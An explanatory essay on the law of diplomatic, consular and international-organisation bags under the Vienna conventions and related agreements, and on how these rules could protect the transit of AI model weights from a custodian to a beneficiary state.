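# Diplomatic bags, state property in transit and the transfer of AI model weights

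## What a diplomatic bag is, and why AI weights might travel in one

A diplomatic bag is one or more packages, of any size, that a state marks as official and uses to carry diplomatic documents or articles for official use. Foreign ministries and their embassies send bags to each other. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined, forbids the host country to open or detain a bag, even if it suspects abuse. Denza (2009), in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, calls secure communication probably the most essential of all diplomatic immunities, since an embassy that cannot report home in confidence can do little of its work. Whether the same rule could protect AI model weights, the numbers that make up a model, depends partly on what a bag is in practice.

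### Seals, labels and couriers

A diplomatic bag can be a canvas sack, but it can also be a crate or a shipping container. The articles for official use inside can be bulky, and Denza (2021), in *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier*, mentions cipher machines and photocopiers. In a 2018 account of the American courier service, Vince Crawley wrote that a modern "pouch" can, as often as not, fill a whole shipping pallet. Britain accepts crates and containers if the papers give their weight and dimensions, according to HMRC's *Glossary*, part of the British customs authority's manual. China is stricter, and in a note to every embassy in Beijing, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) ruled out containers and limited bags that arrive as freight to 100 kilograms and one cubic metre each, and 1,000 kilograms per shipment. The embassy has to declare anything over the limit to customs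 as ordinary goods for official use, or ship it out again. A hard drive would be well within those limits, but a full rack of AI servers would exceed them.

Officials identify a diplomatic bag by the marks on its outside. Britain asks for a seal in wax, metal or plastic, and a tag or label with an official stamp and the address of a head of mission, a head of consular post or a foreign minister, according to HMRC's *FCO guide on diplomatic bags*. The US State Department (2007) had its staff put the words "Department of State Diplomatic Pouch" on each container, along with a unique number on at least two opposite sides. When British officials found a kidnapped Nigerian ex-minister in a crate at Stansted airport in 1984, they did not have to treat the crate as a diplomatic bag because it lacked official seals.

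A diplomatic courier, whom the host country may not arrest or detain, often travels with the bag. The courier carries official papers, one of which states how many packages make up the bag. A government can also entrust the bag to the captain of a commercial aircraft, who carries a similar document but does not become a courier. American couriers try to keep the bag in sight at all times. In Crawley's account, an escort on the tarmac counts the pouches into the hold and watches until the aircraft leaves, while the courier flies with the pouches in case the flight diverts.

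Couriers make some of their journeys by road. For example, one courier brings a truckload of pouches for the US embassy in Stockholm from Frankfurt, where the Americans have a regional office, to Copenhagen, where a rested colleague takes over. The United States is the sending state, because the mission, the couriers and the bag are its own. Sweden is the receiving state, and Germany and Denmark, which the bag only crosses, are third states, or transit states. Sweden agreed to host the embassy and has one of its own in Washington, whereas Denmark's only part in the delivery is to let the truck through.

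### Inviolability and state immunity

Two protections that are easy to confuse cover a state's property abroad. Inviolability forbids officials to enter, open, search or seize something, whatever they suspect. Embassy buildings have this protection, including the Libyan People's Bureau, as Libya had renamed its embassy in London. In April 1984 someone fired from the Bureau's windows at a demonstration and killed a police officer. The building was inviolable, so the police did not go in. *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* (Higgins, 1985) recounts that Britain ended diplomatic relations, let everyone inside leave the country, and only then searched the building, with a representative of the Saudi embassy present, and found weapons. The convention's drafters had considered exceptions for manifest abuse but rejected them because a receiving state could abuse the exceptions.

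State immunity is the rule that one state's courts and officials may not exercise certain powers over another state or its property. Suppose a building firm wins a judgment against a foreign government over an unpaid bill and asks a court to take the money from the embassy's bank account. No one would have to enter the embassy, so the dispute is about the court's power over the money, which usually depends on what the money is for. Denza lists the protection of embassy accounts among the ambiguities that national courts have had to resolve, and describes state immunity and diplomatic immunity as closely intertwined, though different in origin and justification.

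For a package at an airport the difference is a practical one. Customs officers must leave a properly marked bag shut. If the same officers face a crate that belongs to a foreign government but is not a bag, they may be free to look inside, and the owner may have to argue about immunity in front of a judge while the crate sits in a warehouse. (Governments disagree about whether a bag enjoys inviolability in full or only the ban on opening and detention.)

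### Why states leave each other's bags alone

States follow these rules mainly because of reciprocity, since no police force enforces them. Every state that receives bags also sends them, and expects retaliation abroad if it breaks the rules at home. Denza describes a state's own representatives in foreign capitals as "in a sense hostages". Higgins thinks states comply well because the mutual benefit is more visible here than in almost any other area of international law. After the shooting in London, a House of Commons committee examined whether Britain should seek to amend the convention. It doubted that amendment was even desirable, since Britain's many posts overseas relied on the same protections. Higgins adds that a government that fears for its citizens abroad will hesitate to use even lawful responses, whatever the treaty says. About 8,000 Britons lived in Libya at the time.

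Reciprocity has limits that matter for cargo more valuable than dispatches. States can retaliate only against breaches they notice, and Denza observes that states that interfered with couriers' dispatches before 1961 did so covertly and denied it if discovered. Reciprocity also works best when both sides have the same thing to lose. At the conference that adopted the convention, states did not have an equal stake in wireless transmitters, which only the technologically advanced ones then operated. Other governments worried about what might go on in buildings they could not inspect, and the right to install a transmitter became probably the most controversial issue of the conference.

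AI models look more like the transmitters than the letters. Few states produce the best models, so a government that interfered with a shipment of weights would usually put only its own ordinary bags at risk. An international body sending weights would be in a weaker position than a state, because it has no territory on which to retaliate and would need its member states to do so for it.

### Model weights and the idea of a custodian

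Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Many large models need specialised hardware to run, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

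People have already carried model weights by hand. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, with armed security, brought a model's weights to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, in a passage quoted by van der Weij). That August the laboratory announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The delivery was domestic, so it did not pass through foreign customs.

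Most governments have no copy of the strongest models' weights. They use these models through a connection that somebody else controls, and that connection can close quickly. In June 2026, a US export directive cut European agencies off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model ten days after they gained access. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes the best cyber capability available to Europe as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke at will. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will seek assured access to foreign models while building some domestic capacity in case that access fails.

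A copy of the weights protects a state against revocation better than a contract for access does, because nobody can switch the copy off from abroad. But the developer's government may not want the copy to leave until some condition is met. An international body could act as custodian, holding the weights and handing them to the beneficiary state, the state entitled to receive them, once the agreed conditions are met. The condition might be that the developer has stopped serving that state, or that the state has passed a security inspection. This is an ordinary escrow, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties.

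Such a scheme may not be worth the trouble. Anyone can already download open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July the leading ones trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. A custodian would be useful only for closed models whose lead over open ones matters. Leading states may refuse to share those, a risk that Clare, Manning and Dennis raise about strategically important models in general in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would prefer that middle-sized countries build models together, because access to a finished model gives a state no influence over how the developer trained it. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a country with powerful AI could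 steal back what it had placed in escrow.

No treaty custodian of model weights appears to exist as of December 2026, but there are proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes transferring a jointly trained model to a licensed entity in a participating state. Because there is no record of a custodian delivering weights, any account of such a delivery has to reason from deliveries of other cargo.

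### What can go wrong on the way

The custodian's guards and its agreement with the host country protect the weights while they are in its vault, and the beneficiary can protect them once they arrive. In between, the drive carrying them must get past airport staff, customs officers and perhaps a government that would prefer the beneficiary not to have them. If the weights are released because a supplier has cut the beneficiary off, they will travel during a dispute, which may add to the risk. The beneficiary's embassy in the custodian's host country could collect the drive, seal it in a diplomatic bag and send it home. Anyone who interfered with it would then be breaking diplomatic law.

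The simplest problem is detention, in which officials hold the package, perhaps without touching the seal. Crawley reports that American couriers meet airport security staff who do not know the convention or are unwilling to follow it, so officials may hold a package even when no policy tells them to. Delay is more serious for model weights than for a letter, because a model that free competitors will match within months loses much of its value while it is held.

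Copying is worse in one respect, because the drive can still arrive on time with everything on it and the beneficiary may never learn that somebody else has the model too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that developers cannot recall openly released weights and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by further training. The same would hold for a stolen copy, so returning the original drive and apologising would not undo the harm.

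Alteration means that the package arrives with its contents changed. In 1984, security officers at the American embassy in Moscow discovered that electric typewriters bought locally had been altered with devices that recorded every keystroke. American couriers have carried tested equipment from home ever since. Inspectors can take a typewriter apart, but nobody can read through a trillion model weights and see which ones are wrong, so the beneficiary needs some way to compare what arrived with what the custodian sent.

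The last danger is refusal of passage, where a third state declines to let the aircraft land or the truck cross, but does not seize or open anything. If every practical route runs through states that refuse, the beneficiary cannot collect the weights it has a right to.

### The evidence and its limits

Treaties show what states have promised each other, but not whether they keep those promises. Government statements help show whether they do. In the 1980s many states sent comments on bags and couriers to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts such rules, and Denza regards the information they supplied as authoritative evidence of what states do. Such statements still call for some suspicion. Higgins remarks that a government making a political choice may find it convenient to let people think international law restricts what it can do.

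Incidents show how states behave under strain, but only some have come to light. If an intelligence service opened a bag, photographed the contents and resealed it well, the incident would be missing from the record. Courts have applied the Vienna Convention hundreds of times, but according to Denza, mostly to decide whether they had jurisdiction or could admit a piece of evidence. Fewer rulings bear on cargo or data in transit, so much of the analysis has to rely on expert opinion. Security engineering can show what a hostile official with physical access to the drive could do to it, and what the beneficiary could detect afterwards, whether or not the official acted legally.

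## What the treaties say about sealed bags

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is the central text on diplomatic bags, and its seven paragraphs bind the receiving state. If the beneficiary's embassy collects weights from a custodian and sends them home in a bag, the receiving state is the custodian's host country, because the embassy is there. Countries further along the route have duties under Article 40.

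### Article 27, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the receiving state to permit and protect an embassy's free communication for all official purposes. The embassy may use every appropriate means, including couriers and messages in cipher, to communicate with its own government and that government's other missions and consulates anywhere. It needs the receiving state's consent only for a wireless transmitter.

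An embassy's freedom to communicate is wider than its right to use couriers. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), on which the convention is based, explain that an embassy may also communicate freely with other countries' missions and with international organisations. But paragraph 1 mentions couriers only for communication between a state's own government and posts. An embassy can write freely to a custodian, but on the plain reading a diplomatic bag travels between an embassy and its capital or between two posts of the same state. The custodian would therefore have to hand over the drive before the bag's journey began.

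The commission recalled that embassies once had this freedom only with their home government and with their own consulates in the same country. Because of air travel, dispatches began to pass through intermediate posts. A beneficiary with no direct flight from the custodian's host country could therefore send the drive to its embassy in another capital first.

Paragraph 2 makes the embassy's official correspondence inviolable and defines it as all correspondence relating to the mission and its functions. The commission put this rule before the one on bags because it wanted to protect official letters whether or not they travel in a bag. How far the paragraph protects electronic messages is a separate question.

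Paragraph 3 is one sentence, with no exceptions: "The diplomatic bag shall not be opened or detained." The convention gives a diplomat's personal luggage less protection. Customs officers may inspect it, in the presence of the diplomat or a representative, if they have serious grounds to presume that it contains forbidden goods. A diplomat who packed the drive in a suitcase would be relying on this weaker rule. Article 24 makes an embassy's documents inviolable wherever they are, but the diplomat would have to convince customs officers that a drive full of weights was an embassy document.

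Paragraph 4 limits the contents of each package to diplomatic documents or articles intended for official use, and requires visible marks on the outside. It does not prescribe a particular mark. Nelson (1988), in *"Opening" Pandora's Box*, notes that some countries insist on an official seal, but as an administrative matter.

Paragraph 5 protects the courier, and paragraph 6 allows a government or an embassy to appoint one for a single trip. *Second report on the status of the diplomatic courier* (1981), which the Bulgarian lawyer Alexander Yankov wrote for the commission, says that these ad hoc couriers are cheaper than a permanent service and that many countries by then used them more than professionals. Most are officials, but Belgium's rules allowed ordinary citizens. A beneficiary could therefore appoint the engineer who had checked the drive at the vault. A professional courier's immunity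 lasts until he or she leaves the country, but an ad hoc courier's ends on delivery of the bag. An engineer who delivered the drive to an intermediate embassy would therefore have no courier's protection after leaving the building.

Paragraph 7 lets the captain of a commercial aircraft carry a bag and lets the embassy send someone to collect it from the captain. The bag keeps its full protection, but the captain gets none. According to the United Nations record, one member said in the commission's 1958 debate that an aircraft captain hardly needed any special inviolability. But if a government charters an aircraft to carry its bags and a courier flies it, the commission saw no reason to treat that courier differently from one who drives a car.

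Paragraph 7 does not mention ships, but Denza reports that states apply the same rule to them. Governments also send bags as post or air freight, with shipping papers in place of the courier's document. Yankov argued that these bags deserve even more protection because no courier is watching them, which is also a good reason to send a drive containing model weights with a courier.

### Why the ban on opening comes before the limit on contents

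Governments had more room to object to a bag before 1961. Denza and Nelson describe an earlier custom that let a receiving state challenge a suspect bag. The sending state then chose whether to take it back unopened or allow a supervised inspection.

The commission's first draft, by A.E.F. Sandström of Sweden in 1955, kept an exception that allowed an inspection if there were "very serious grounds" for presuming illicit contents, the receiving state's foreign ministry consented and someone from the embassy was present. It did not mention the sending state's consent. According to Yankov, Sandström withdrew the exception in 1957 after finding nothing like it in any national law on the subject. Those laws do not necessarily contradict the custom, since under it a challenge led to an inspection only if the sending state agreed.

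Some members of the commission wanted the bag to be inviolable in all circumstances, while others feared abuse. The commission compromised by making the rule absolute in the article but acknowledging in the commentary that foreign ministries had occasionally permitted a bag to be opened with an embassy representative present. It still stressed the "overriding importance" of inviolability there.

In 1958 Sandström proposed a single paragraph that defined the bag by its permitted contents and then banned opening it. The commission rejected it because a reader might conclude that the ban applied only to bags with permitted contents. According to Nelson, Ricardo Alfaro of Panama objected that the paragraph mixed two ideas. The Soviet member, Grigory Tunkin, said the commission had already agreed that inviolability was absolute. He added that the sending state also had a duty regarding the contents,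 though it was very difficult to find out whether the state was complying.

Several governments tried again at the 1961 conference in Vienna. France proposed inspection in the presence of an embassy representative, and the United States wanted receiving states to be able to reject a suspect bag. Ghana's amendment, which would have given the sending state the right to withdraw a suspect bag unopened, lost by 43 votes to 8, with 14 abstentions. Britain took over a stronger version drafted by the United Arab Republic. It would have let the receiving state require withdrawal if it had serious grounds for suspicion, and lost by 37 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions. Tunkin, who now led the Soviet delegation, warned that a government could use such a power to block communications "for genuine or invented motives".

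Customs officers with good information that a sealed bag contains heroin might argue that a package of heroin is not a diplomatic bag, so paragraph 3 does not apply to it. This argument has some support. The commission's commentary defines a bag as a package "containing documents and (or) articles intended for official use", and the Soviet delegation conceded in 1961 that a bag's inviolability depended, in theory, on its contents.

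But officials cannot confirm what is in a bag without opening it, so under this argument any suspicion would justify a search, and the rule would protect nothing. The argument also revives the reading that the commission separated the two paragraphs to prevent. The defeat of Ghana's proposal proves little, because a sending state can presumably take back its own bag without it. The vote on the British amendment is better evidence, because delegates chose directly whether a receiving state could turn away a suspect bag, and most of those voting said no. Denza and Nelson both conclude that the bag's protection does not depend on its contents, and the drafting history supports them.

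A sending state that smuggles heroin in a diplomatic bag still breaks paragraph 4. The receiving state can protest, expel diplomats without giving reasons, or end diplomatic relations, but it cannot open the bag.

The requirement for external marks appears in the same paragraph as the limit on contents, but it is easier to check because officials can see at once whether a package has the marks. Without them, nothing distinguishes the package from ordinary cargo, which is why the missing seals mattered so much at Stansted in 1984. For someone sending weights, a badly labelled box is a greater legal danger than a dispute over its contents.

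### What counts as official use

The convention does not define "articles intended for official use". According to Denza, the sending state's regulations determine which items qualify, and those regulations should take account of relevant import and export laws. Nelson's examples include passports, government seals and coding equipment. Yankov lists code manuals and confidential materials, and connects the permitted articles to the mission's functions.

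Whether model weights qualify depends partly on whose official use counts. The embassy would only forward the drive to ministries at home and would never run the model itself. Article 36, on customs duties, covers articles "for the official use of the mission", but Article 27 omits "of the mission". The 1961 conference also rejected a French and Swiss amendment that would have limited a bag to items necessary for the mission's functions. A beneficiary could cite the omission and the rejected amendment to argue that use by its government is enough.

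A government that opposed the transfer would answer that Article 27 protects an embassy's communications and does not let the embassy act as a freight agent. The beneficiary has the stronger argument on the wording, at least if its own ministries will run the model. Its case would be much weaker if the embassy were forwarding the weights to a private company that planned to sell access to them.

Export law may cause more trouble. If the custodian's host country restricts the export of model weights, an embassy that sends them out in a bag could be breaking local law, even though no one is allowed to open the bag. The host could then accuse the embassy of abuse and expel the diplomats involved. An export exemption in the custodian's agreement with its host would avoid this problem.

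### The consular bag

Many of the same arguments came up at a 1963 conference on consular law, and this time the advocates of an exception won. The committee handling the issue adopted a joint amendment by 46 votes to 15, with 3 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteenth Meeting* (1963). Supporters argued that governments already distinguished between diplomatic and consular bags. Opponents replied that a phrase like "serious reasons" left too much to the receiving state's judgment.

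Article 35 of the resulting *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations* begins with the usual ban on opening or detaining the bag. But if the receiving state has serious reason to believe that a consular bag contains something improper, its officials may ask a representative of the sending state to open the bag in front of them. If the sending state refuses, the bag goes back to its place of origin. The limit on contents is also a little tighter, since articles must be intended "exclusively" for official use.

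Yankov found several practical problems with supervised opening. Officials might hold the bag until a representative arrives or, if opening is refused, until there is transport to take it back. The two governments may also disagree about what counts as official. Article 35 does not specify how closely officials may look, and Yankov distinguished between checking the physical contents of the packages and studying them. Checking a drive would reveal a small metal box, while studying it would mean connecting it to a computer, which the beneficiary could hardly accept.

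Returning a bag to its place of origin works badly when the bag is leaving the country. Yankov cites the legal scholar L. T. Lee, who observed that the rule does not account for bags sent by a consulate in the receiving state. If a beneficiary's consulate sent the weights in a bag from the custodian's city, the local authorities could stop the transfer without breaking the seal. They could demand that the bag be opened and, after a refusal, return it to the consulate.

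A consulate can avoid this exception by using a diplomatic bag, which Article 35 expressly allows. A member of the commission had warned in 1960 that consulates would turn to the diplomatic bag if states refused them a bag of their own. Two governments can also agree to drop the exception between themselves, as Poland and Austria did in a 1974 treaty.

A government with no embassy or consulate in the custodian's host country might send a special mission, a temporary delegation with a particular task. Under the 1969 Convention on Special Missions, the receiving state may not open or detain the mission's bag, but the contents must be for the mission's official use. Collecting the weights could be the mission's whole purpose, which would help meet that requirement. But according to Denza, the convention has attracted only limited support, so the beneficiary would first have to check that the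 host country had joined it.

### Bags of international organisations

Article 27 covers the missions of states, so it gives an international custodian no right to send its own bags. The International Law Commission noted in 1958 that special conventions governed the privileges of most international organisations.

Section 9 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) bans censorship of the UN's official communications. It also entitles the UN to postal and telecommunications rates and priorities at least as good as those a member state gives any other government. Section 10 lets the UN use codes, and send and receive "its correspondence by courier or in bags" with the same immunities as diplomatic couriers and bags.

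Section 10 mentions correspondence but not articles for official use. A government could accept that it must not open a United Nations bag and still object that a drive of model weights does not belong in one. The wording for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a little wider. Section 11 of its *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) covers "correspondence and other official communications". It also allows security precautions, but only ones that the agency and the state concerned have agreed on.

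Both clauses are older than the 1961 convention. The more natural reading is that organisations' bags have whatever immunities diplomatic bags have now, because the clauses equate the two without fixing a date. A hostile government might still argue that "the same immunities" meant those diplomatic bags had when the clauses were written, and custom then allowed a state to challenge a suspect bag. A new treaty could settle the point by referring to Article 27.

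| Type of bag | Who may send it | What it may carry | May the receiving state have it opened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic (1961 convention) | An embassy and its own government, missions and consulates, to one another | Diplomatic documents; articles for official use | No |
| Consular (1963 convention) | A consulate and its own government, missions and consulates, to one another | Official correspondence and documents; articles exclusively for official use | On serious suspicion it may ask the sending state to open the bag; if refused, the bag goes back |
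| Special mission (1969 convention) | A temporary mission, using the embassy's bag where practicable | Documents or articles for the mission's official use | No |
| United Nations (1946 convention) | The organisation | Its correspondence | No, as for a diplomatic bag |
| IAEA (1959 agreement) | The agency | Correspondence and other official communications | No, as for a diplomatic bag, subject to agreed security precautions |

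A custodian may get more help from the clauses on property than from those on bags. Both agreements make the organisation's property immune from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", with no need for a seal or courier. The IAEA agreement extends this protection to property that is merely in the agency's custody, or that the agency administers to further its statutory functions. A body that holds weights for others would want the same definition.

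Under this model, the timing of the handover matters. If the beneficiary takes ownership and possession of the drive at the vault, the drive is no longer the custodian's property when it reaches the airport, and the beneficiary needs its own diplomatic bag. If the custodian's staff carry the drive and hand it over in the beneficiary's capital, the custodian's immunity covers the whole journey, at least in countries that have accepted the agreement.

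### What a new custodian would have to obtain

A new organisation starts with none of these rights, and even its own members may not be automatically obliged to grant them. The United Nations convention takes effect for each member only when that member accedes to it. When the IAEA's board approved the 1959 agreement, it stated that its approval did not commit the governments represented on the board, and it invited members to accept the text "if they see fit".

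New organisations commonly copy these models. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) reports that 91 countries had signed the 1947 convention for the United Nations' specialised agencies by the end of 1982. It adds that drafters often reuse that text when a government invites a new organisation to set up its headquarters. But a headquarters agreement is made only with the host country, so it would protect a custodian's courier only there. Other countries along the route would owe the custodian nothing until they made commitments of their own.

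Copying the old wording would also leave gaps. Both models lift import and export restrictions only on articles for the organisation's own official use, but weights on their way to a beneficiary are arguably for the beneficiary's use. The custodian's treaty should therefore state that delivering weights is one of the custodian's official functions. It should also allow the custodian's bags to carry storage devices as well as correspondence, and protect property in the custodian's care until the beneficiary signs for it. The host, the beneficiary and each country where the courier might land would have to accept these terms.

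Negotiating such a treaty could take years. The beneficiary could use its own diplomatic bag without a new treaty if it has an embassy in the host country and both states have joined the 1961 convention. The main weakness of this option is a possible dispute over whether the weights are for official use. The host could settle this in advance by confirming in writing that it regards the weights as permitted contents.

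### Written rules and actual conduct

The wording of a treaty cannot show whether customs officers and intelligence services obey it. The drafting papers give some reason to doubt that they do. The commission knew that governments had opened bags, and 22 of the 65 delegations in the vote on the British amendment wanted the power to turn away suspect bags. Yankov reports that when the United Nations returned to the subject in 1980, some representatives said that the existing rules were adequate and that the problem was the political will to observe them. Denza nevertheless says that compliance with the 1961 convention as a whole has been high.

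## What third states must let through, and where no treaty binds them

The American embassy in Stockholm has its diplomatic bags trucked through Denmark, a third state. Article 27 bans opening or detaining the bags, but it binds the receiving state, which here is Sweden. Article 40 of the same 1961 convention sets Denmark's duties. Denmark may not have to let a bag in, but once the bag is inside the country, Denmark's duties are about as strict as Sweden's.

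### Messages, couriers and bags in transit

Paragraph 3 of Article 40 requires third states to give official messages crossing their territory, including coded ones, the same freedom and protection as the receiving state does. They must also give diplomatic couriers and bags in transit the same inviolability and protection that the receiving state is bound to give. If a pouch crosses Denmark by road on its way to Stockholm, Danish police therefore may not open it, just as Swedish police may not.

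The wording differs slightly between messages and bags. For messages, the comparison is with the treatment that the receiving state actually gives, while for bags it is with the treatment that it owes. If Swedish officials began opening pouches, Denmark could not follow their example. (How the rule on messages applies to data routed through third states is less clear.)

If the third state requires a visa, a courier has this protection only with one. The bag needs no visa, so if a country on the route refuses the courier, the sending state can still entrust the bag to the captain of a commercial flight, and the third state must not open it. A captain is a poor substitute for a courier when the bag holds model weights, because nobody would be travelling with the drive solely to watch it.

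Even a diplomat benefits from having courier's papers. Paragraph 1 protects diplomats in a third state only when they are travelling to their post, returning to it, or going home. It would not cover a diplomat stationed in Nairobi who flew to the custodian's city to collect a drive. An embassy's technical staff have even less protection, since paragraph 2 only requires third states not to hinder their passage on the same kinds of journey. An embassy engineer without courier's papers would therefore have no inviolability in a third state.

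Paragraph 4 extends all these duties to people, messages and bags that are in a third state because of force majeure, an event outside their control such as a storm or an engine failure. The bag is protected in any case, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the visa condition still applies to the courier. Applying it would make little sense, since a courier on a diverted flight will rarely have a visa for a country they did not plan to visit. An obstructive border officer could still read the paragraph that way.

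Governments can also cause diversions. In May 2021 Belarusian authorities used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius land in Minsk, where they arrested a journalist on board. Belarus is a party to the 1961 convention, so it would have owed full protection to any courier on that flight and to the courier's bag. A sending state that doubted Belarus would meet this obligation would want a route that avoided the country.

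### Whether a third state must admit a bag

Article 40 protects bags "in transit" but does not expressly oblige a third state to let the transit begin. In its 1958 commentary, the International Law Commission recorded two views on this problem and did not go further into the matter. One view was that a third state should generally grant free passage to diplomats and couriers, because all states have an interest in diplomatic relations running normally. But some pointed out that a state is entitled to control which foreigners enter.

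The visa condition favours the second view, at least for couriers, because a state that may require a visa may presumably refuse one. Paragraph 2 also includes a duty not to hinder the passage of embassy staff, while the paragraph on bags has no such wording. But a duty to protect bags in transit would be worth little if every country on the route could turn them back for no reason. When the International Law Commission returned to couriers in the 1980s, one of its draft articles would have required the transit state to let the courier in. States never turned the drafts into a treaty.

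A third state probably does not breach Article 40 if it stops a bag at the border and sends it back unopened, but it does if it admits the bag and then holds it.

A beneficiary can strengthen its position by routing the bag through one of its own embassies. The host country is then the receiving state for the bag, and Article 27 requires it to permit the embassy's free communication. Turning the bag away would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The beneficiary might therefore prefer a longer route through capitals where it has embassies to a shorter one through a country where it has none.

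Air travel gives third states more control. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A government's own aircraft, such as a military transport, may not fly over another country without permission. Scheduled airlines also need permission, but they usually have it under standing agreements. A state may also prohibit aircraft from carrying particular articles above its territory for reasons of public order and safety, and may search a foreign civil aircraft that lands. These powers do not allow officials to open a diplomatic bag on board, but if a state can refuse the aircraft entry, it can keep the bag out without opening it.

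Even a president's aircraft has no general right to cross another state's airspace. In July 2013 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, was flying home from Moscow when several European countries denied or delayed permission to cross theirs, apparently because they suspected that Edward Snowden was on board. The aircraft landed in Vienna and stayed overnight. A beneficiary that sent its own jet for the weights would face the same risk. It might do better to put its courier on a scheduled flight, which a government can block only by disrupting the airline and other passengers. A route over the high seas would be better still, because no state controls the airspace there. If the custodian's vault and the beneficiary are both near a coast, a long-range aircraft may not need to cross a third state.

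### Which treaties bind which countries

The 1961 convention binds only the states that have joined it, but nearly all have. The United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2025) and the Dutch government's treaty database both give the number of parties as 193, including the Holy See and Palestine. Palau and South Sudan are the only UN members missing. Taiwan and Kosovo are not listed either, and a courier is much more likely to change planes in Taiwan than in South Sudan.

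A state that has not joined a treaty also has no rights under it. South Sudan therefore cannot rely on Article 40 to protect its own bags when they cross Kenya, even though Kenya has joined.

Treaty coverage is much patchier for international organisations. The 1946 convention on the United Nations' privileges had 162 parties in December 2024, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*, so 31 UN members had not joined. The parallel convention for bodies such as the World Health Organization has 131 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies*. In March 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency listed only 100 parties to the 1959 agreement on its own privileges.

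| Agreement | Parties | Whose bags it protects | Missing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) | 193 | States' | Palau and South Sudan, among UN members |
| UN privileges convention (1946) | 162 | The United Nations' | 31 UN members |
| Specialised agencies convention (1947) | 131 | Those of UN agencies such as the World Health Organization | About a third of UN members |
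| IAEA privileges agreement (1959) | 100 | The IAEA's | The United States, France, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Ethiopia, among others |

The countries missing from the IAEA's list matter more than their number suggests, because couriers may change planes in them. Paris, Dubai, Doha and Addis Ababa are all in countries that have not accepted the agreement. Some of these countries may protect the agency in other ways. The United States, for example, does so mainly through a domestic statute on international organisations. But a legislature can change such a statute without asking the agency.

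A state can join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state. Chile joined the IAEA agreement in 1987 but reserved the right to expropriate the agency's property, by law, on grounds of public importance or national interest. The Dutch treaty database also shows that Russia, China and many others rejected the clauses that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice without their consent. If one of these states held an IAEA shipment, the agency could complain but could not take the case to the court unless that state agreed.

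States have also reserved rights over diplomatic bags. When Bahrain joined the 1961 convention in 1971, it claimed a right to open a bag if there were serious grounds for presuming that it contained articles whose import or export the law prohibited. Article 40 requires a third state to give bags in transit the same protection that a receiving state must give, so Bahrain could argue that it need not protect a bag changing planes in Manama any more than one addressed to an embassy there.

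The Dutch government's database lists objections to Bahrain's reservation from 17 governments, including the Soviet Union, the United States, Germany and Japan, but none to Chile's. Some of the objections came more than a decade after the reservation. Governments defended a rule that protects their own bags, but none did the same for an organisation's property. An international custodian should therefore not expect other countries to protest much on its behalf unless its treaty obliges them to.

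### What customary law adds

Customary international law binds states because they generally follow its rules and regard them as obligatory, so it can bind a state that has joined no treaty. It probably gives Palau and South Sudan much the same duties as other states toward the contents of a state's diplomatic bag. Messengers between rulers had protection centuries before the convention, and nearly every state has now accepted the modern rule in writing. The Soviet Union, Ukraine and Hungary all described the bag's inviolability as a principle recognised in international practice when they objected to Bahrain's reservation. The Netherlands went further, stating that the rule still bound Bahrain under custom despite its reservation.

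The Dutch position also shows where custom becomes uncertain. In the same document, the Netherlands offered Bahrain a reciprocal arrangement for opening suspect bags in front of an embassy representative. States may agree to depart from a customary rule, so the offer does not contradict the Dutch position, but it hardly suggests that the Dutch government thought every bag must always stay shut. The United States and Belgium instead treated the convention as in force with Bahrain except for the provision covered by Bahrain's reservation. On that view, only custom protects an American bag in Bahrain. Bahrain could then argue that the older custom of challenging suspect bags, which Denza describes, survives for states that never accepted the new rule.

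Customary law gives less support for a right of entry. The International Law Commission could not settle in 1958 whether third states had to grant passage, and states have since kept their visa requirements and control of airspace. A claim to a customary right to cross a country against its government's wishes would therefore be weak.

For organisations, custom is weaker still, although member states usually owe something under the organisation's founding treaty. Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the organisation the privileges necessary for its purposes in each member's territory, as the preamble to the United Nations convention of 1946 recalls. The 31 members outside the convention are therefore not free to treat a UN bag as they like. The IAEA's statute has a similar article, and Indonesia and Pakistan acknowledged in their reservations to the 1959 agreement that some immunities follow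 from the statute itself. But states can disagree about which privileges are "necessary", and the word is unlikely to persuade an official at a cargo terminal.

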